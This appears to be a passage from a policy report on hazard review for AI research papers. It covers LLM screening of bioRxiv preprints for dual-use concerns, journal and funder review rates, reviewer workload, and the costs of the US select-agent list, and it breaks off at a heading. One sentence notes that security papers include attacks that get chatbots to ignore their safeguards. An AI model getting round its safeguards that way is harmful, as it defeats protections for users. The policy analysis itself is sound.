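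A "bio" label would have flagged the entire collection, because everything on bioRxiv is biology. Even if every preprint the model picked out were hazardous, reviewers would have had to read about 96 preprints for each hazardous one, or 196 if only the DURC criteria counted. The second figure is close to the invented example's 1 in 200 by coincidence.

The true rate of hazardous preprints is probably lower, because a high score does not mean that a preprint is dangerous, and Sharma and colleagues explicitly say they are not claiming that it does. One paper their method flagged was a study of how a bat coronavirus might spill over into people, which is ordinary public health research. They also instructed the model to count indirect evidence, such as an experimental design that only implied a concern. No experts checked the results on a large scale, so we don't know what share of the 232 would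 have worried a biosecurity specialist.

The scores were not very stable either. The researchers measured how well the three runs agreed, using a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By convention, 0.80 is reliable and 0.67 is good enough for tentative conclusions. GPT-4.1 reached 0.67 on only 8 of the 17 criteria and 0.80 on none.

Changing the model made a bigger difference. When the researchers scored the same preprints with gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, the average across all criteria was 0.19, compared with 1.16 for GPT-4.1. If gpt-oss-120b had done the flagging, the count would probably have been far below 232.

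Other limits could mean the true rate is higher than the estimate. The model had only titles and abstracts, but details that would help an attacker are more likely to be in the methods section or the code. The newest 1,000 preprints were also not a random sample. A bird flu outbreak, for instance, could cause a surge of papers on one virus for a few months, making the newest work unrepresentative.

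The word filter may have excluded some hazardous papers. To check, the researchers scored 500 random preprints that it had excluded, and the average score was 0.02 out of 5. This is good evidence that most of the excluded papers were irrelevant, but a low average doesn't rule out a few exceptions. The filter excluded about 50,000 preprints, so if 1 in 500 of them should have been flagged, the estimate of 548 flagged papers would rise by about 100.

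This weakness matters more for machine learning than for the rest of biology. A paper on a general protein design tool might not name any pathogen or toxin, and the filter would drop it before it reached the language model. The study could therefore have missed some of the computational papers that a "bio" label is supposed to catch.

### What journals found

Human reviewers have flagged papers at much lower rates. In 2003, a group of 32 journal editors agreed to look out for papers whose potential harm outweighed their benefit. Rappert (2014) collected the results in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*. The American Society for Microbiology, which publishes some of the main journals on bacteria and viruses, gave extra biosecurity review to only 3 of 16,000 sampled manuscripts. The Nature Publishing Group identified 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008 as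 having dual-use potential, and rejected none of them for that reason.

These rates are about 1 in 5,300 and 1 in 2,600. The language model's rate for DURC criteria was at least 13 times higher, even though work on dangerous pathogens should make up a larger share of submissions to the microbiology journals than to bioRxiv.

Part of the gap arises because Sharma and colleagues counted preprints whose abstracts touched on a worrying subject, while the journals counted manuscripts that an editor thought worth a second look or judged to have dual-use potential. Counting only papers that should not appear in their current form would give a still lower number. Gordon, Casini and colleagues (2023), in *Biorisk Management Case Study*, report that the microbiology society's journals had never rejected or redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns, though they had sometimes published one with an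 accompanying editorial.

Carelessness at those journals is unlikely to explain this record. By 2023, software searched each manuscript for worrying words and the names of select agents, and staff answered a set of questions about misuse. An editor-in-chief reviewed any manuscript that either check flagged, sometimes with a committee that included current and former members of the US government's biosecurity advisory board.

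Most journals did much less. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey of 400 randomly chosen life sciences journals, of which 155 replied. Only 7.7% of the journals that replied had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts, and 5.8% had reviewed such a manuscript in the previous five years. One editor had never heard the term "dual-use" but had handled papers that turned out to be dual-use, and a journal like that would report a rate of zero even if it had published such papers.

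### What funders found

Funders also found few cases. Rappert reports that the Wellcome Trust, a large British funder of medical research, flagged two applications for possible misuse between 2009 and early 2014. It turned both down because the science was not good enough, not because of the possible misuse.

The most useful figures come from NIH, which reviewed its projects in early 2012, around the time of the first federal DURC policy. It found 785 that used high-consequence pathogens or toxins and designated 10 of them (1.3%) as DURC.

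All of these projects involved a dangerous agent, so the figure roughly shows how a trigger based only on a list of agents would perform. Such a trigger would be far narrower than a "bio" label, but 98.7% of the projects it flagged would still not have been DURC.

All ten DURC projects were among the 381 that NIH funded at outside institutions, and none were among the 404 in its own laboratories. The two groups are nearly equal in size, so a split this uneven would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. Either the agency's own scientists were doing different kinds of work, or the people who assessed that work applied a different standard. If the standards differed, the 1.3% figure partly depends on who assessed the projects.

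A more recent survey reported higher numbers than these, but it asked about whole institutions rather than individual projects. In *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, 28 of 54 respondents at government institutions said their workplace conducted what they considered to be DURC, as did 5 of 29 at commercial ones. By this measure, a university with 2,000 biology projects would count as conducting DURC if just one of them qualified.

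| Who did the counting | What they looked at | What they counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology, in Rappert | 16,000 manuscripts | 3 given extra biosecurity review | 1 in 5,300 |
| Nature Publishing Group, in Rappert | 74,000 biology submissions | 28 with dual-use potential | 1 in 2,600 |
| Sharma and colleagues | 52,713 biology preprints | about 269 flagged on DURC criteria (scaled up) | 1 in 196 |
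| NIH, in Rappert | 785 projects with dangerous agents | 10 designated as DURC | 1 in 79 |

### Are the low counts believable?

The journal figures could mean that hazardous papers are extremely rare. They stayed rare even though the US government greatly increased biodefence spending after 2001, which funded a lot of the research most likely to cause concern.

Rappert thinks the way reviewers work also keeps the numbers down. They usually judge one paper at a time, and a single paper seldom adds much to what is already public, so someone can nearly always argue that the danger existed before. Reviewers also tend to assume that research has benefits but expect proof of its risks. And many scientists know little about how anyone might misuse their work, which matters when the review relies on authors to report risks.

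Some authors also deal with hazards before review. In 2013 researchers described a new type of botulinum toxin but left out its genetic sequence because no treatment for it existed. In a 2007 survey of American scientists, nearly one in six said they had changed something about their research because of worries about bioterrorism. Only 16% of those invited completed the survey, and they may have been unusually concerned about the subject.

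So the journal counts could well be too low. It is hard to say by how much, and no count of hazardous papers will be exact, because experts disagree even about papers they have studied closely. In one of the best-known cases in the field, the US biosecurity advisory board recommended in late 2011 that details be removed from two papers on making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. A few months later, after seeing revised versions and new information, the board reversed its decision, but the vote on one of the papers was 12 to 6.

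### How many hazardous papers would the labels find?

By the earlier estimate, a "bio" label would flag 860 to 2,340 machine learning papers a year. At the Nature group's rate, fewer than one of those papers would be hazardous in a typical year. At the rate that Sharma and colleagues found for DURC criteria, between 4 and 12 would be.

Both rates come from biology as a whole, and the rates for machine learning papers could be higher or lower. These papers usually don't include laboratory work, but they may come with a tool that readers can apply to many pathogens or toxins. Of the biological AI tools that RAND found for its index, it put about 1% in the top risk class and left most unscored. That 1% is a little higher than the rate for DURC criteria on bioRxiv and much higher than the journals' rates.

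On this evidence, a "bio" label would probably have a precision of 1% or less. It could be much lower, and in that case the best argument for the label would be the amount of harm a single hazardous paper could do.

There seems to be no similar count for security papers. The 100 listings from 2025 give a rough idea of what a "cyber" label would flag. Of the 46 that list machine learning or artificial intelligence, roughly a dozen present an attack, judging by their titles. Nearly all of these attacks target machine learning models, for example by getting a chatbot to ignore its safeguards. Most of the other papers are about defensive work, such as detecting malware, spotting intruders and protecting data.

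Judging by titles alone, PoCo is the clearest candidate for a hazard review. It uses AI agents to write exploits for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. Auditors use these proof-of-concept exploits to show that a flaw is real, but a thief could use them too. One such paper in a sample of 46 would mean about 80 among the 3,650 that the wide version of the label would flag each year. That rate would be much higher than any of the biology figures for papers, but it rests on a single title, and another sample of the same size could easily contain none or three.

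## What would it take to review the flagged papers?

The "bio" and "cyber" labels together might flag 2,200 to 6,000 machine learning papers a year on arXiv alone. The reviewers' workload would depend on how far each paper gets through the review. A harmless paper might take a few minutes, but a doubtful one could occupy several specialists for weeks.

### The steps of a review

A full hazard review would probably have five steps: an initial sorting, an expert reading, a discussion with the authors, a decision, and a record of what happened.

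The first sorting clears papers that are obviously harmless. The sorter needs to know enough machine learning to follow an abstract and enough biology or security to spot a possible hazard, such as a paper on protein stability that is about a toxin. At the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which cover language processing, ethics chairs sort the papers that reviewers have flagged. They aim to finish within 48 hours, according to ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook*.

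Expert readers then work out what a malicious person could do with the paper that they couldn't do before. A machine learning researcher can judge whether the method works and how easily someone could adapt it to a different target. But judging how useful the output would be in a laboratory requires a virologist or toxicologist, and a security paper requires someone who writes exploits. Few people have both kinds of knowledge, so most papers would need two readers.

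Conferences have had trouble matching experts to papers even for ordinary ethics review. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that 92 of the 105 ethics reviewers knew about bias and fairness, which came up in 34 papers. Only 34 reviewers knew about privacy and security, which came up in 51 papers. The list of specialisms did not include biological misuse.

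Reviewers need enough practical sense to suggest changes that reduce the danger without ruining the paper. They can ask the authors about anything the paper leaves open, such as whether the model also works on toxins, but they may not get a reply. In 2021, authors replied to 140 of the 452 ethics reviews at NeurIPS.

The decision needs someone with the authority to delay or refuse a paper, who can weigh its benefits against the readers' fears.

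The record should include what worried the readers, what the authors changed and who approved the result. Whoever keeps it needs to know about information security, because a collection of papers withheld as dangerous would be worth stealing.

A record also matters because authors can take a rejected paper elsewhere. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) followed 446 papers that reviewers had flagged on ethical grounds at ICLR, another large machine learning conference. The papers were rejected or withdrawn, and their authors later released new versions. In 370 cases (83%), the authors had not changed the methods or procedures that caused the concern. Some authors had made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after the rejection. Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier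 flags when they resubmit.

That 83% may make ethics review look weaker than it is, since the study could not count authors who abandoned a project because of a flag. The 83% also includes 153 papers whose authors mainly changed the wording. In a hazard review, rewording could be enough if it removed the dangerous detail.

### What DURC review cost institutions

*Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (2018), by Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues, is the fullest account of what DURC review has involved for American research institutions. They interviewed people whose work fell under the select-agent rules or the DURC policies, including scientists, biosafety staff, public health laboratories and companies, about the time and money they had spent on complying and the work they had given up as a result.

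Berger and colleagues spoke to too few people to tell how common each cost was, and they did not try to add the costs up. They also left out the funding agencies' side of DURC review.

Setting up the reviews took little effort. Most institutions already had biosafety committees that looked for dual-use problems in planned experiments, and adapted them. One institution only had to replace a rotating group of committee members with a permanent one. Reviewing research already under way took more effort. One university needed several rounds of discussion with NIH because they disagreed about which projects the policy covered.

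The ongoing work was heavier, particularly at institutions with a lot of research on the listed agents. Some reviewed every project on a listed agent, although only a small fraction proved to be DURC. At one university, fewer than half of the projects the review committee read went on to larger committees, and only some of those were DURC. The committee members had other jobs, so some institutions hired staff to do the first sorting. Institutions had no outside money for this and paid for it from overheads or research funds.

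Approval could be slow too. Once a committee had decided that a project was DURC, the 2014 policy allowed up to five months for writing a plan to reduce the risks and getting the funding agency to approve it. Berger and colleagues did not measure how long approvals actually took. Scientists who thought of a new experiment between committee meetings sometimes had to wait for the next meeting, because the members were too busy to hold an emergency one.

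Set-up costs might also be low for a large AI company that already has safety and security teams, or for a conference that already has ethics reviewers. They would probably not be low for a small machine learning group. Its university may have a biosafety committee, but that committee has had little reason to learn to judge a protein design model.

### What machine learning conferences have handled

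Machine learning conferences already handle many flagged papers. NeurIPS reviewers flagged 265 papers for ethics review in 2021. They flagged 502 in 2023 (NeurIPS, 2023) and 958, or 5.5% of submissions, in 2024 (NeurIPS, 2024). At ICLR, Nishi and colleagues counted 107 flagged papers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026.

So a conference can process about as many papers as the "bio" label flagged in the invented example of 10,000 papers. Most of these ethics reviews, though, dealt with issues such as consent, bias, copyright and privacy. They show that organisers can find readers and send them papers, but give little evidence of how hard it would be to judge a biological hazard.

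Ethics reviewers are volunteers, and NeurIPS had 377 of them in 2024. If every flagged paper got two reviews, each reviewer had about five to write, which was the most NeurIPS asked of anyone. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) report in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* that the organisers invited 328 people that year and only 128 agreed. The pool has grown a lot since then, but virologists who understand machine learning are much rarer than people who can comment on consent or bias.

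Security conferences have similar committees. For *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 security and privacy researchers, some of whom had chaired programme or ethics committees. Interviewees valued the ethics committees but worried that serving on one took people away from ordinary reviewing, when reviewing time was already short. Several junior researchers wanted to consult the ethics committee before starting a project, but at least four senior researchers thought there weren't enough people to offer that.

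Ethics reviews rarely stop a paper. In 2021 NeurIPS rejected one paper on ethical grounds and accepted eight others on condition that the authors made changes. All eight eventually got in. ACL was stricter in 2025. Its *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences* lists 262 flagged papers for that year's conference, of which 154 got an ethics review and 10 were rejected on ethical grounds.

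Many flags are false. In 2022, NeurIPS reviewers flagged 115 main-track papers without naming a problem. The ethics chairs had to arrange manual checks of all 115, and 103 had no apparent ethical issue. In *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* (2024), Alikhani and Prabhakaran complain that a "huge majority" of flags in ACL's shared reviewing service came without a reason. They also tell reviewers that a high-stakes subject, such as medicine or law, does not by itself justify a full ethics review. Flagging every paper labeled "bio" or "cyber" would go against that advice, although they were writing about ethics in general and not about weapons.

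One advantage of a subject label over these flags is consistency. In 2021 NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two committees. One committee flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Two people would agree far more often about whether a paper concerns proteins, though they might still disagree about whether it is dangerous. When two ethics reviewers read the same flagged paper that year, they disagreed about whether it had any ethical issue in about a quarter of cases.

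### Working out the hours

Berger and colleagues advise estimating the cost of a review policy by counting every proposal that reviewers read, not just those that turn out to fall under the policy. The two totals differ greatly when hazardous papers are rare.

In the invented example, the "bio" label flagged 1,000 papers, five of them hazardous. If two reviewers each spent three hours on every flagged paper, the review would take 6,000 hours, or about three and a half working years of 1,700 hours. The five hazardous papers would account for 30 of those hours.

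The reviewers would spend 1,200 hours for each hazardous paper they found, assuming they recognised all five. If 50 of the papers were hazardous and they recognised them all, they would spend 120 hours for each. At $100 an hour, the year's reading would cost $600,000, or $600 a paper. A large AI company could easily afford that, but a volunteer-run conference might struggle.

Under the same assumptions, reviewing the 2,200 to 6,000 arXiv papers that the two labels might flag would take 13,200 to 36,000 hours, or roughly 8 to 21 working years.

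The three-hour figure is a guess. In 2021, NeurIPS did not require its ethics reviewers to read whole papers, but they found it hard to judge a paper without doing so. Checking the code or a trained model as well would take longer. A few difficult papers would add relatively little to the total. If ten of the 1,000 papers each needed another 100 hours of expert argument, the total would rise by a sixth.

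The share of papers sent on to full review matters much more. At ACL's 2024 conference, the chairs found that 75 of the 391 flagged papers (19%) needed a full ethics review, according to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024). At the 2025 conference, 59% got one. If a sorter spends ten minutes on each of the 1,000 papers in the example and sends on 19%, the total time falls from 6,000 hours to about 1,300. At 59%, it falls to about 3,700.

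A sorter could save even more time by passing on fewer papers, but an expert would never see a hazardous paper that the sorter cleared in ten minutes. Sorting is therefore worthwhile only if the sorter can reliably recognise harmless papers, which is probably easy for a paper on reading mammograms and much harder for one on a general protein design tool.

### Delay

Conferences run ethics review alongside ordinary reviewing, so it need not cause much delay. In 2026, NeurIPS set aside two weeks in July for the main ethics reviews and about three more for urgent ones. But *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) warns that reviewing flagged papers in more detail could delay decisions on them.

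A hazard review has a harder timetable because it would have to happen before researchers first post a paper online. Machine learning researchers often do that within weeks of finishing the paper, so a conference would find a hazard too late. Nothing else holds up a paper at that stage, so researchers would notice every extra day.

Papers also arrive in bunches. Four full-time reviewers could handle the 1,000 papers in the example if they came in evenly through the year. But if 300 arrived in the two weeks before a big conference deadline, the reviewers would need about 13 weeks to clear them, even if no other papers came in.

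A researcher who had to wait that long could lose credit for an idea if a rival group published first. Berger and colleagues point out that a delay of weeks or months can do lasting damage to a scientist's career when it falls near a deadline for a grant, a job or tenure. A review office could promise to release any paper it had not objected to within, say, ten days. This would limit the delay, but during a backlog it would also release papers that nobody had read.

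### Keeping reviewers alert

If 1 flagged paper in 200 is hazardous, a full-time reviewer who spends three hours on each will come across a hazardous one about every four months. A volunteer who reads five papers a year will come across one about every 40 years. Both would probably read later papers less carefully than the first.

None of the conferences seems to have measured whether reviewers miss more problems as false flags increase. There is some evidence of a similar effect on authors. In 2025, USENIX Security, a leading security conference, required an ethics section in every submission, even if the work raised no ethical question. Two junior researchers told Hantke and colleagues that they filled the section with text copied from other papers or had a language model write it. In the first round under this rule, the conference rejected over 20% of submissions, mainly because authors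 had left the section out.

A review office could test its readers by mixing in a few old papers with known hazards and seeing who catches them. This would add to the reading, but it would help the office estimate what share of hazardous papers its readers catch, which it could not do from ordinary papers.

### Sorting with AI

Software could do much of the first sorting. In 2021 and 2022, the NeurIPS organisers ran keyword searches late in the process and found papers on subjects such as surveillance that reviewers had failed to flag. Bengio and colleagues recommended that later organisers flag papers automatically from the start. A language model can do more than a keyword search because it can read the whole paper and give reasons for flagging it.

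Suppose a model reads the 1,000 flagged papers and passes 100 to the experts. The experts' reading time falls from 6,000 hours to 600. If all five hazardous papers are among the 100, one in every 20 papers they read is hazardous instead of one in 200, which should also help them stay alert.

We don't know how many of the five the model would catch. The two language models in the bioRxiv screen disagreed widely. Newer models are much more capable, but someone would still have to test them on papers that specialists had already judged.

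ACL has used software in this way for an easier problem. An automated system looked for doubtful citations in papers that ACL's 2026 conference had accepted, people checked every citation it flagged, and the organisers rejected over 100 papers for citing work that did not exist (ACL, 2026). That problem is easier because anyone can find out in a few minutes whether a cited paper exists, while there is no definite answer to whether a protein design tool would help a poisoner.

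Confidentiality is another obstacle. NeurIPS (2026) strictly limits how reviewers on its evaluations and datasets track may use language models, partly because authors share their submissions in confidence. Sending a paper that might be hazardous to an outside company would itself be a disclosure. The organisers would need to run the model on their own computers or have a firm agreement with the company that runs it.

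People could also spot-check the papers the model clears. A researcher whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed suggested that ethics committees read a random sample of unflagged papers. In the example, one expert could read 90 of the 900 cleared papers in 270 hours, which would bring the total to 870 hours, or about half a working year. The sample would reveal if the model had missed dozens of hazardous papers. But if the model had missed only one, there would be a 90% chance that it wasn't in the sample.

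## What did select-agent listing do to pathogen research?

A chilling effect on research is much harder to measure than the hours reviewers spend, and the US select-agent list provides the longest record of such an effect. The list is far narrower than a "bio" label, but a laboratory that holds a listed agent has much heavier duties than an author who has to wait for a review.

### How the list grew

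In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris ordered plague bacteria from a culture collection, using forged letterhead for a laboratory that was really his house in Ohio. Harris had trained in microbiology and had links to Aryan Nations, a white supremacist group, but no law prevented him from buying the bacteria. When he phoned to complain about slow delivery, his description of his plans made the staff suspicious, and police later found the unopened vials in his car. Morse (2015) recounts the case in *Pathogen Security*. Morse worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and co-chaired the committee that designed the government's response, so he knows the history well but is not a neutral judge of the results.

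Congress ordered the select-agent list in 1996, and the first version took effect in April 1997 with 42 agents and toxins. A laboratory had to register before shipping or receiving a listed agent, but it could keep agents it already had, such as anthrax, without reporting them.

That gap mattered in 2001, when mailed letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people and killed five of them. The FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held the bacterium, and the CDC's records were probably incomplete. Congress then passed the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which barred certain people from possessing select agents, including anyone convicted of a crime that carries more than a year in prison. A 2002 bioterrorism law required laboratories to register if they possessed or used an agent, even if they never transferred it. It also extended regulation to agents that cause disease in livestock and crops.

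The rules that followed applied the same controls to every agent, so lumpy skin disease virus, which infects cattle but not people, was controlled as strictly as anthrax. According to Morse, the government's biosecurity advisory board recommended in 2009 that officials either shorten the list or divide it by risk. In a 2010 executive order, as copied on the website CustomsMobile, the president warned about discouraging legitimate research and directed officials to designate the most dangerous agents as "Tier 1" and consider shortening the list. Officials put 13 agents in Tier 1, and stricter rules for those agents followed in 2012. The list still included 65 agents and toxins in early 2015.

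### What a listed laboratory has to do

An institution that wants to work with a select agent must describe the planned research, the rooms and the people who will have access. Inspectors visit the institution before they approve it. The FBI checks each person's records, and the clearance lasts three years. Once approved, the institution needs permission for every transfer and must immediately report any theft, loss or accidental release.

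A registered institution also has to keep its registration up to date. The Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC and the Department of Agriculture run together, approved 960 amendments in 2024, or about four for each registered institution. More than half changed the stated aims of a project or its attachments. A scientist who wants to follow up an unexpected result may therefore have to file an amendment first.

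Some experiments need separate approval, such as making an agent resistant to a drug if that could make the disease harder to control. The Federation of American Scientists reports that two violations of this requirement led to penalties ranging from $40,000 to $1 million.

Laboratories that hold Tier 1 agents must also put three physical barriers around them, install an intrusion alarm, and arrange for guards or police to arrive within 15 minutes of a breach. They must assess whether staff are suitable for the work, both before and after they start. *Trimming tiers* (2025) adds that laboratories should limit how many people have access and who can enter outside working hours.

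*The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* (2012) describes how government agencies that work with select agents have added their own, stricter programmes for security and accountability on top of the listing rules. The people who draw up a list may therefore have little control over how others later use it.

### More papers, but fewer per dollar

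In 2010, Dias and colleagues, a group led by Elizabeth Casman at Carnegie Mellon University, published the main attempt to measure the list's effect on research. They compared research on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after 2002, correcting for papers that the rules would not affect, such as review articles. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not on the list. A change that also appeared in *Klebsiella* research probably had some cause other than the list.

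By most measures, research on the two listed agents grew. The number of papers published each year rose, as did the number of scientists and institutions in the field, and institutions collaborated more with one another. Research spread out, although Dias and colleagues had thought it might become concentrated in a few institutions that controlled access to the agents. Morse reports that military laboratories also began to collaborate more on work with live pathogens.

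There were exceptions. Collaboration between American and foreign scientists grew for Ebola but shrank for anthrax. It shrank in anthrax research that did not involve possessing live, virulent bacteria, which is odd because the rules should have affected that work least. Research on listed pathogens also seemed to have trouble keeping people. New scientists entered the field after 2002, even after adjusting for the extra funding, but many soon left, and *Klebsiella* research did not have the same turnover. Some of those who left may have been graduate students who had finished their degrees.

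The largest change was in the number of papers for each million dollars of research funding:

| Organism | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Fall | Fall relative to the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold | 3.7-fold |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold | 1.5-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (not on the list) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold | – |

An anthrax paper cost about $59,000 in funding before 2002 and about $333,000 afterwards. In Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Casman says the cost per paper rose perhaps fivefold for anthrax and twofold for Ebola.

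Those factors don't account for the control. *Klebsiella* papers per million dollars fell by about a third. If anthrax research had followed the same course, it would have gone from 17 papers per million dollars to about 11, but it fell to 3, which is 3.7 times lower. Ebola research would have gone from 14 to about 9, but it fell to 6, which is 1.5 times lower. These ratios are approximate because the figures are rounded. The true anthrax figure could be anywhere between 2.5 and 3.5, which would put the relative fall between 3.2-fold and 4.4-fold.

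The accounts of the study also disagree about the control, *Klebsiella*. Graber, in *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*, a *Scientific American* podcast, reports that its figures stayed the same. Morse, whose account is more detailed, reports that they fell from 26 to 17. If Graber were right, the whole fall in anthrax and Ebola papers per dollar would need an explanation specific to those agents.

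### Was the list to blame?

The new laws coincided with a large increase in funding. The Scientist's *Bioterrorism Research* reports that Congress authorised $1.5 to $1.75 billion for bioterrorism research at one NIH institute in 2003, up about sixfold from $270 million in 2002.

A jump like this lowers papers per dollar even if scientists are as productive as before, because papers come out years after the grant. Suppose an institute spends $10 million a year on a disease and its scientists publish 100 papers a year, each about three years after the money arrives. If the budget rises to $60 million, they will still publish only 100 papers a year for the next three years, so papers per million dollars will fall from 10 to fewer than 2. The effect wears off once the new papers appear, but Dias and colleagues had at most eight years of data after the jump. *Klebsiella* research presumably had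 no such surge, so comparing the two would not remove this effect.

The money may also have paid for different kinds of research. The number of American facilities able to do high-containment research grew after 2001, according to the National Research Council's *United States High-Containment Biological Labs and Regulations*. Work in these laboratories is slow and expensive whether or not the pathogen is listed, because the staff have to be protected from it. Morse points out that the study did not account for the kind of research people were doing, the rising price of laboratory animals, or the cost of animal experiments under high containment. For example, a project to test an anthrax vaccine in monkeys might cost millions and produce one paper.

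He also mentions that universities were making scientists pay more of their own salaries from grants. This objection is weaker because the change would have affected *Klebsiella* researchers too, so the comparison should already allow for it.

The difference between anthrax and Ebola is another reason for caution. Both were under the same rules at the time, but the relative fall was much larger for anthrax. The new security rules may have changed less for Ebola laboratories, which already worked under the tightest containment. Alternatively, anthrax research may have attracted more of the new money after the anthrax letters. The published figures fit either explanation.

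Still, the list must account for some of the fall, because scientists described losing time and money to its requirements. Some told Casman that paperwork had doubled the time their work took, and that research money was paying for guards, cameras and walls. In a survey from 2004 and 2005 that Morse cites, about 40% of select-agent researchers said they had used research funds for required security upgrades. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at an Army laboratory, told Grant that she had waited about a month for access to the highest-containment laboratory in 1998. By 2010, a new arrival waited six to nine months to enter even the level below it for training, though the Army's own rules were part of the reason.

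The relative falls of 3.7-fold and 1.5-fold are probably upper limits on the list's effect, since most of the other likely causes would also have produced relative falls. According to Graber, Dias and colleagues concluded that the laws had made anthrax and Ebola research significantly less efficient without seriously inhibiting it.

### Researchers who changed subject

Totals like these can hide people who left, because newcomers with new grants replace them in the count. The interviews by Berger and colleagues are more useful here, though they don't show how common each experience was.

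The clearest case is the coronavirus that causes SARS. When the government added it to the list in 2012, many scientists studying it closed their research programmes and moved to unlisted pathogens. One of them, who knew the rules from working with another select agent, switched mainly to avoid the administrative work. About seven years later, a related coronavirus caused the COVID-19 pandemic. Nobody seems to have measured whether the abandoned research would have helped.

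Other scientists stayed in the field but did some of their experiments on weakened strains or harmless relatives of the pathogen. Those results may not hold for the dangerous strains.

One researcher estimated that administrative work for select agents took 20–25% of his time. Inspectors sometimes interpreted the same rule differently from one year to the next, so laboratories had to rewrite their plans and procedures. Graduate degrees that involved select agents took one to two years longer than average.

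Background checks and suitability assessments could also cost more than $2,000 for each person with access to a Tier 1 agent. Checks took one to a few months for Americans and could take much longer for foreign nationals, so some laboratories stopped hiring foreigners rather than pay them to wait. Several institutions cut back or ended programmes for visiting scientists, one of the ways newcomers had learned the techniques.

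A sensible safety rule soon became expensive for pathogen research. In 2015, officials discovered that Defense Department laboratories had sent out anthrax samples that might still have been alive, because the method meant to kill the spores had not always worked. A 2017 rule therefore required each institution to prove that its own methods worked. Testing them cost from about $100,000 for two of the less dangerous agents to several million dollars for a larger collection, and the money came from research budgets. Nearly a year later, several virus laboratories still had no approved method, partly because their safety committees did not know what standard inspectors would accept.

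Berger and colleagues found that several universities had hired few or no select-agent researchers in recent years but had continued to hire people to study tuberculosis and similar pathogens, which also need high containment but are not on the list. This suggests that the list itself made a difference, apart from the difficulty of working with dangerous pathogens. It is not proof, because grants for biodefence may have become scarcer than grants for tuberculosis in the same years.

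### Samples that laboratories destroyed or stopped testing

Some of the researchers who lost work had no interest in weapons or in select agents as such. John Galgiani of the University of Arizona studied valley fever, a lung disease common in southern Arizona that people catch by breathing in a soil fungus. He relied on other laboratories to send him strains from patients. After the rules tightened, those laboratories began destroying the samples instead, according to The Scientist. His attempt to find out why the disease had become so common stopped.

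Scientists have suggested that many laboratories destroyed whole collections of microbes when the rules arrived, to avoid registering. Morse responds that nobody knows how many of these collections would have disappeared anyway for lack of money, and that the program tried to find new homes for them. In December 2002 the government expected its new rules to affect more than 1,500 institutions and to cost each of them between $23,400 and $730,400, as Brickley reported in *Sweeping controls on select agents*. Ten years later the program had a little over 400 registered facilities. The gap is consistent with many institutions choosing not to register, but the forecast may have been too high, and some institutions probably held agents they had no real use for.

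Listing also hindered testing for disease. Unregistered laboratories are allowed to identify a select agent in a patient or an animal, but they must report it within seven days. Some veterinary laboratories told Berger and colleagues that the paperwork and the risk of a penalty for mistakes had led them, or laboratories like them, to stop offering tests for select agents. The loss of these tests could delay the discovery of an outbreak.

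### Fewer institutions, fewer people

The program's statistics show a long decline in the number of registered institutions. Berger and colleagues report that 27 institutions gave up their registrations in 2015, and another 16 did so in 2016. Some wanted less administrative work, but others had changed their research or moved it to another institution, and the published totals do not separate these reasons.

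The number of registered institutions fell by about a fifth, from 291 at the end of 2015 to 230 at the end of 2024, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. The number of people with approved access fell by about a third, from about 13,200 at the end of 2012 to 8,902 at the end of 2024. Approved transfers of agents halved, from 463 in 2015 to 231 in 2024.

Of the 105 institutions that withdrew between 2015 and 2024, 43 left in the first two years. The other 62 left more slowly, at about eight a year. In 2024, three withdrew and seven joined. The field seems to have shrunk after the 2012 rules and then settled, rather than declined steadily, but separating the effect of those rules from earlier trends would require figures from before 2012.

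Fewer registrations are also partly what the government wanted. Each laboratory that gives up its anthrax leaves one less place to steal it from, and Berger and colleagues found that institutions had rearranged their rooms so that fewer people would have access to Tier 1 agents. If an institution kept a vial that nobody used, its withdrawal did research no harm and improved security a little. Losing an active laboratory does harm research, but the registration figures count either case as one withdrawal.

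### Taking agents off the list

The government has to review the list every two years, so in principle it can correct an over-inclusive entry. By early 2015 it had removed the Valley fever fungus, but only years after laboratories had destroyed Galgiani's samples.

Three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect cattle, pigs and goats and cause long fevers in people, appear to have come off the list when the government changed it on 16 January 2025. This is probably the most important recent change. In 2024, these species were the three agents that institutions most often registered with the CDC, ahead of anthrax and plague. The Federal Select Agent Program's 2024 annual report mentions the change but doesn't name the agents removed or give the reasons.

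The same report suggests why *Brucella* was a poor fit for the select-agent list. Laboratories notified the CDC of 240 identifications of the three species in 2024, and 229 of them came from human patients. People catch these bacteria from animals and unpasteurised milk, so an attacker could find them without breaking into a laboratory. Hospitals had to file a report whenever they diagnosed a case.

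Removing such common agents would make later registration figures hard to compare with earlier ones. If the number of registered institutions drops after 2024, some will have left because their work no longer requires registration rather than because the rules deterred them.

An institution can also ask the program to exempt a weakened strain. In 2024 the agriculture side of the program received one new request, for a strain of African swine fever virus, and refused it.

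### What the country got for it

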